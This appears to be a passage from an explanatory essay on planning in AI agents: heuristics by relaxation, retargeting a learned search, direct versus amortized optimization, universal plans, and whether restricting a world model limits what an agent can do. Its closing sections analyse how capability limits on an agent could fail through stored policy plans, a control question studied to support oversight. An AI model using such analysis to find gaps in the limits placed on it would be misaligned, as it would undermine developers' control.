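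Efficient search also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. A general method called relaxation can produce them, even though they seem to tie a search to one task. Relaxation drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the solution of the easier problem as a guide.

Suppose the delivery robot is in a grid maze and its destination is six squares east and three squares north. Without walls, the trip would take nine steps, so no real route can be shorter. If the robot already knows a 13-step route, it can abandon any partial route that is eight steps long and still seven squares from the destination, because the total would be at least 15. For a new destination, the robot calculates new distances by the same rule. The rule depends on the layout of the building, whereas the stored values of 8 for rooms A and B were useful only for deliveries to G.

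Wentworth expects training to favor such a search because it is compact. A network that faces many different problems needs fewer parameters for one search and shared heuristics than for a separate solution to each problem. If he is right, researchers with good enough tools could find the search and the network's own representation of some other goal, then make that goal the search's target. They would change only the overall goal, and the search would still set its own subgoals.

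Byravan and colleagues' experiments give some support to heuristics of this kind. Their trained proposals helped the OP3 robot reach many different targets, even though the network that produced them had no information about the target. But proposals from one type of task could hurt learning on another.

### Whether training would produce one general search

Critics of Wentworth doubt that networks learn a single general search, mainly because specialized methods need much less computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on the generator that produced those plans. Giving the search a new goal would achieve little if the generator kept producing plans for the old one.

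Some parts of Stockfish are specialized for winning. Its evaluations estimate who is likely to win, and any stored endgame tables record which positions are won or lost. If its goal became keeping as many pawns as possible, the rules of chess and the search procedure could stay, but the evaluations would have to change and the tables would be useless. A network trained to play well with limited computation would probably develop similar goal-specific shortcuts.

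Wentworth answers that a general planner can generate new heuristics by relaxing a problem's constraints, and keep those that depend only on the environment. This shows that a redirectable search is possible, but not that training would preserve the mechanism for generating heuristics in a network that only ever needs one set.

The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on what the network has to do in training. If other parts of the network call a search with many different goals, building one goal into it would make the search worse. If the whole system pursues one final goal, training can put that goal into every heuristic without hurting performance. AlphaGo Zero was trained only to win at Go, so it is weak evidence about a system trained on thousands of kinds of tasks.

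DRC is an intermediate case. It was trained on many Sokoban levels but with one kind of reward. Its plan extension kernels work when boxes and targets are in new places, but its bias toward short routes is built into the way it extends them, so changing a stored goal would not be enough to make it favor long routes.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of optimization by when the optimizing happens. Direct optimization computes a response to each situation as the system faces it, as tree search does, while amortized optimization applies a function that a network learned in training.

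The same objective can be optimized directly or through amortization. Suppose developers have a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. They can optimize directly by generating 100 answers to each question and returning the one with the highest score. Or they can amortize the optimization by using the scores to train the language model to give high-scoring answers on its first attempt.

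Millidge expects advanced systems to combine direct and amortized optimization, because amortization saves so much computation. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on his essay, treats the two as ends of a spectrum. It also notes that each can improve the other, as in expert iteration.

Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers would still behave differently far from their training data. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, even if it is unlike any seen before. An amortized optimizer with unlimited computation only becomes a perfect model of the solutions in its data. Its behavior in unfamiliar situations depends on how well the network generalizes, and Millidge expects it to stay fairly close to past behavior. He concludes that the safety of a direct optimizer depends mostly on its objective, while the safety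 of an amortized one also depends on its training data.

This contrast is clearest for a network that imitates a fixed set of examples, and less clear when the training data come from optimization. Expert iteration moved AlphaGo Zero's network far from its random initial policy, and Dreamer's policy improves on its own earlier behavior. Both networks may stay close to their training data, but the data can include very unusual solutions.

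Millidge suspects that a network with a fixed number of layers and no recurrence could not easily contain a powerful direct optimizer, because direct optimization usually involves many rounds of search. Some critics reply that nobody knows which computations direct optimization requires, and that networks can represent a very wide range of algorithms. The lookahead in Leela's policy network modestly supports the critics, though it may be only sophisticated pattern matching.

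The opposite objection is that a network can behave as if it were pursuing a goal without searching for ways to achieve it, because training may have selected habits that usually achieve it.

Evidence about unfamiliar situations partly supports Millidge. In Alver and Precup's comparison, the agent that searched did significantly better on altered grids than the one that acted on stored values. Hamrick and colleagues also say that background planning, like model-free methods, is brittle in unfamiliar situations. But MuZero is a hybrid, and in their experiments its amortized parts limited what its direct search could do in new mazes.

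### Planners that depend on learned priors and values

A third view treats that limitation as normal. In any large domain, a planner can examine only a tiny share of the possibilities, so most of its competence lies in choosing which to examine and judging what it finds. An empty Go board allows 361 first moves and 360 replies to each, or 129,960 two-move sequences. The 800 simulations that MuZero runs per move could cover about 0.6% of them. The prior and the value function make the search useful, and both come from experience in one domain. Without them, the planner is a short program that can run in any domain but plays badly in almost all of them.

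The policy prior also changes what the search optimizes. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues shows that MuZero's visit counts track the solution to a regularized problem, in which the search seeks high estimated value while staying close to the prior. He and colleagues add that this indirectly accounts for the model's uncertainty, because the actions the prior favors are also the ones whose outcomes the model has learned to predict. MuZero's prior therefore helps indicate where predictions can be trusted, which would otherwise be left to the world model.

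The replacement failures are good evidence that these parts had adapted to one another, but weaker evidence that a planner can never be separated from its domain. In LeWorldModel, CEM plans without a trained prior or value function and often succeeds on short tasks. How closely a planner must be adapted to its domain probably depends on how many possibilities it faces and how much computation it has. A general sampling method is enough for a few simulated movements, but the same approach failed for a humanoid robot with 20 degrees of freedom.

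### Stored plans for every situation

If priors and values account for most of an agent's performance, the agent might manage with no planner at all, provided it had stored a good action for every situation. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argues that this is impractical. He calls such a store a universal plan, a policy whose actions the agent can always carry out immediately.

His argument counts how many such plans there are. An agent with n sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1, can face 2ⁿ situations. If it has a actuators that it can switch on or off in any combination, there are

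(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

different universal plans. Suppose engineers want to build the plan as a circuit of simple logic gates with two inputs each. With g gates, they can build at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits. For most plans to have a circuit, the second number must be at least about as large as the first. With one actuator, this takes about 63 gates for 10 sensors, 31,000 for 20 and 20 million for 30. The circuit for a typical plan therefore grows exponentially with the number of sensors, even if all it decides is whether to act.

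Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replies that the count applies only to arbitrary functions. Otherwise it would also rule out vision, because most functions of a million pixels need an astronomically large circuit. Real tasks have structure that a much smaller circuit can exploit. Chapman demonstrated this with one of Ginsberg's examples, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake." His program, Blockhead, copies a stack of blocks using a circuit of 152 gates. It acted correctly in a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways.

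Blockhead has no model of the blocks and does not compare possible futures. It marks a few places in the image, such as the next block to copy and the top of the pile covering a block it needs, and ignores everything else. Its circuit is small partly because a separate visual system finds and tracks those places. Ginsberg had already objected that the sensors in an earlier solution supplied nearly finished answers. Chapman's visual operations for Blockhead are more general than those sensors, although the program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of recognizing them in an image.

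Policy networks strengthen Chapman's side of the argument. They learn structure without an engineer having to specify it, and the ChessBench transformer plays well in positions it has never seen. The size of a complete table is no longer a serious objection to storing plans in a network.

Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, prove that if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, some planning domains have no universal plan that is small, fast and complete. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the domain. It is complete if following it eventually reaches the goal from every situation where that is possible.

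The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. For a given n, the actions and the goal are the same for every puzzle, and the starting situation encodes the conditions. The goal can be reached exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no successful plan needs more than 8n³ + 2n steps. An agent with a small, fast and complete universal plan could therefore solve every puzzle of that size quickly by following the plan, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

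The result covers neural networks as well as tables and circuits, and it applies equally to a search with a small fixed budget. A network could still solve nearly all the problems it meets. The advantage of search is that an agent can spend more time on a hard problem. Ginsberg suggests that the ability to improve performance by thinking longer is a reasonable definition of cognitive behavior. DRC has this ability to a limited extent, but a network that makes a single pass does not.

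Ginsberg's position is also milder than his subtitle, *An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*, suggests. He accepts stored plans for locomotion and video games, and he does not deny that an agent can prepare for every reasonably likely situation. He is concerned with the unlikely ones. In one example, a baby keeps knocking over blocks someone is trying to stack. After a few attempts, the person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. Chapman concedes that Pengi, an earlier system with the same design as Blockhead, works in only one domain and cannot handle some kinds of novelty.

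*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans meant to cover all situations from plans that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. MuZero's policy network is like the second kind, except that it produces an answer even when it has nothing relevant stored. A hybrid agent needs some way to detect these cases and search for longer.

### From a reusable search to the reach of a world model

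If one search algorithm can plan in any domain, it may seem that an agent's world model determines what it can plan. The argument has three premises:

1. One search procedure can serve many domains if it receives a world model and a goal for each.
2. All of the agent's knowledge about a domain is in its world model.
3. The agent's actions come from the search.

An agent whose world model contains no chemistry would then be unable to carry out a plan that depends on chemistry. Developers could therefore limit what an agent can do by limiting what its model covers.

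Jonsson and Backstrom's work supports the first premise. They describe a planner of constant size that works in every domain of the type they study, because it receives the domain description and the goal as inputs. It may take a very long time to find a plan, and if the agent replans after every action, it has to find the shortest one. Suppose a robot has to press a button and can also switch a lamp on or off, and its planner always proposes flipping the lamp switch before pressing the button. Each plan would work if the robot carried it out in full, but a robot that replans after every step will switch the lamp on and off forever.

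Amortization leaves this premise standing, because storing plans in a network does not make a general search impossible. But the existence of such a search does not show that a particular trained agent contains one or relies on it. The other two premises are about the agent itself, and amortization weakens both:

| Premise | Pure search | Pure policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search can serve many domains | holds | holds, but the agent does not use it | holds for the algorithm, not for its learned guidance |
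| All domain knowledge is in the world model | holds if the search has no other guidance | fails | fails in part |
| Actions come from the search | holds | fails | holds in part |

The argument is sound for pure search, with two qualifications. A good model is necessary for reliable planning but not sufficient, since the search may not find the right plan in the time available. The limit may also be temporary, because an agent that keeps updating its model, as AdaJEPA does after every action, can learn the missing facts once it starts acting in the new domain.

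Removing the world model after training does not change how a pure policy behaves, provided the policy can still interpret its observations, because its weights already encode the finished plans. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a policy that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals contains enough information for an observer to reconstruct the transition probabilities.

Limiting the world model before training the policy has more effect than limiting it afterward. If a policy learns entirely from experience simulated by the model, as Dreamer's does, it can only practice what the model can simulate. But policies can also learn from human recordings, from a stronger program's choices and from rewards in the real environment. A developer who wanted to keep chemistry out of a policy would have to keep it out of all of these sources.

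In a hybrid agent, knowledge stored in the policy prior can direct the search even when the world model is uninformative. Suppose MuZero's prior gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the search finds no difference in their results because the model has learned nothing about this part of the domain. The search then selects actions based only on the prior and the visit counts. After 50 simulations, the visits are 36, 12 and 2, so the agent chooses the first action 72% of the time at a temperature of 1. The search therefore returns the prior almost unchanged, along with any plan the prior absorbed in training.

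In practice, a neural world model that has learned nothing about chemistry would still make predictions about it, and many would be wrong. These errors might steer the search away from a good stored plan or toward a bad one, so the damage could be greater than in the example. Findings by He and colleagues suggest that the prior limits such damage only where the model has learned from similar actions.

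In a hybrid agent, a limited world model still restricts the search's ability to improve on stored plans or combine them in new ways. If the prior proposes a familiar chemical procedure but one ingredient is missing, a search with an accurate model might find a substitute. Without that model, the agent has to rely on what it has learned about similar cases through its policy and values. The argument therefore applies better to new plans than to old ones, and the boundary between them depends on how far the policy generalizes.

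Developers could measure part of this directly by testing the agent in the restricted domain, first with its policy alone and then with search that gives all actions equal prior probabilities and uses no learned values. If the policy succeeded alone, that would show that limiting the model had left usable plans in the policy. If the search succeeded, that would suggest that the model still contained more about the domain than the developers had intended. Failure in both tests would be less conclusive, because the policy and the search might still succeed together.
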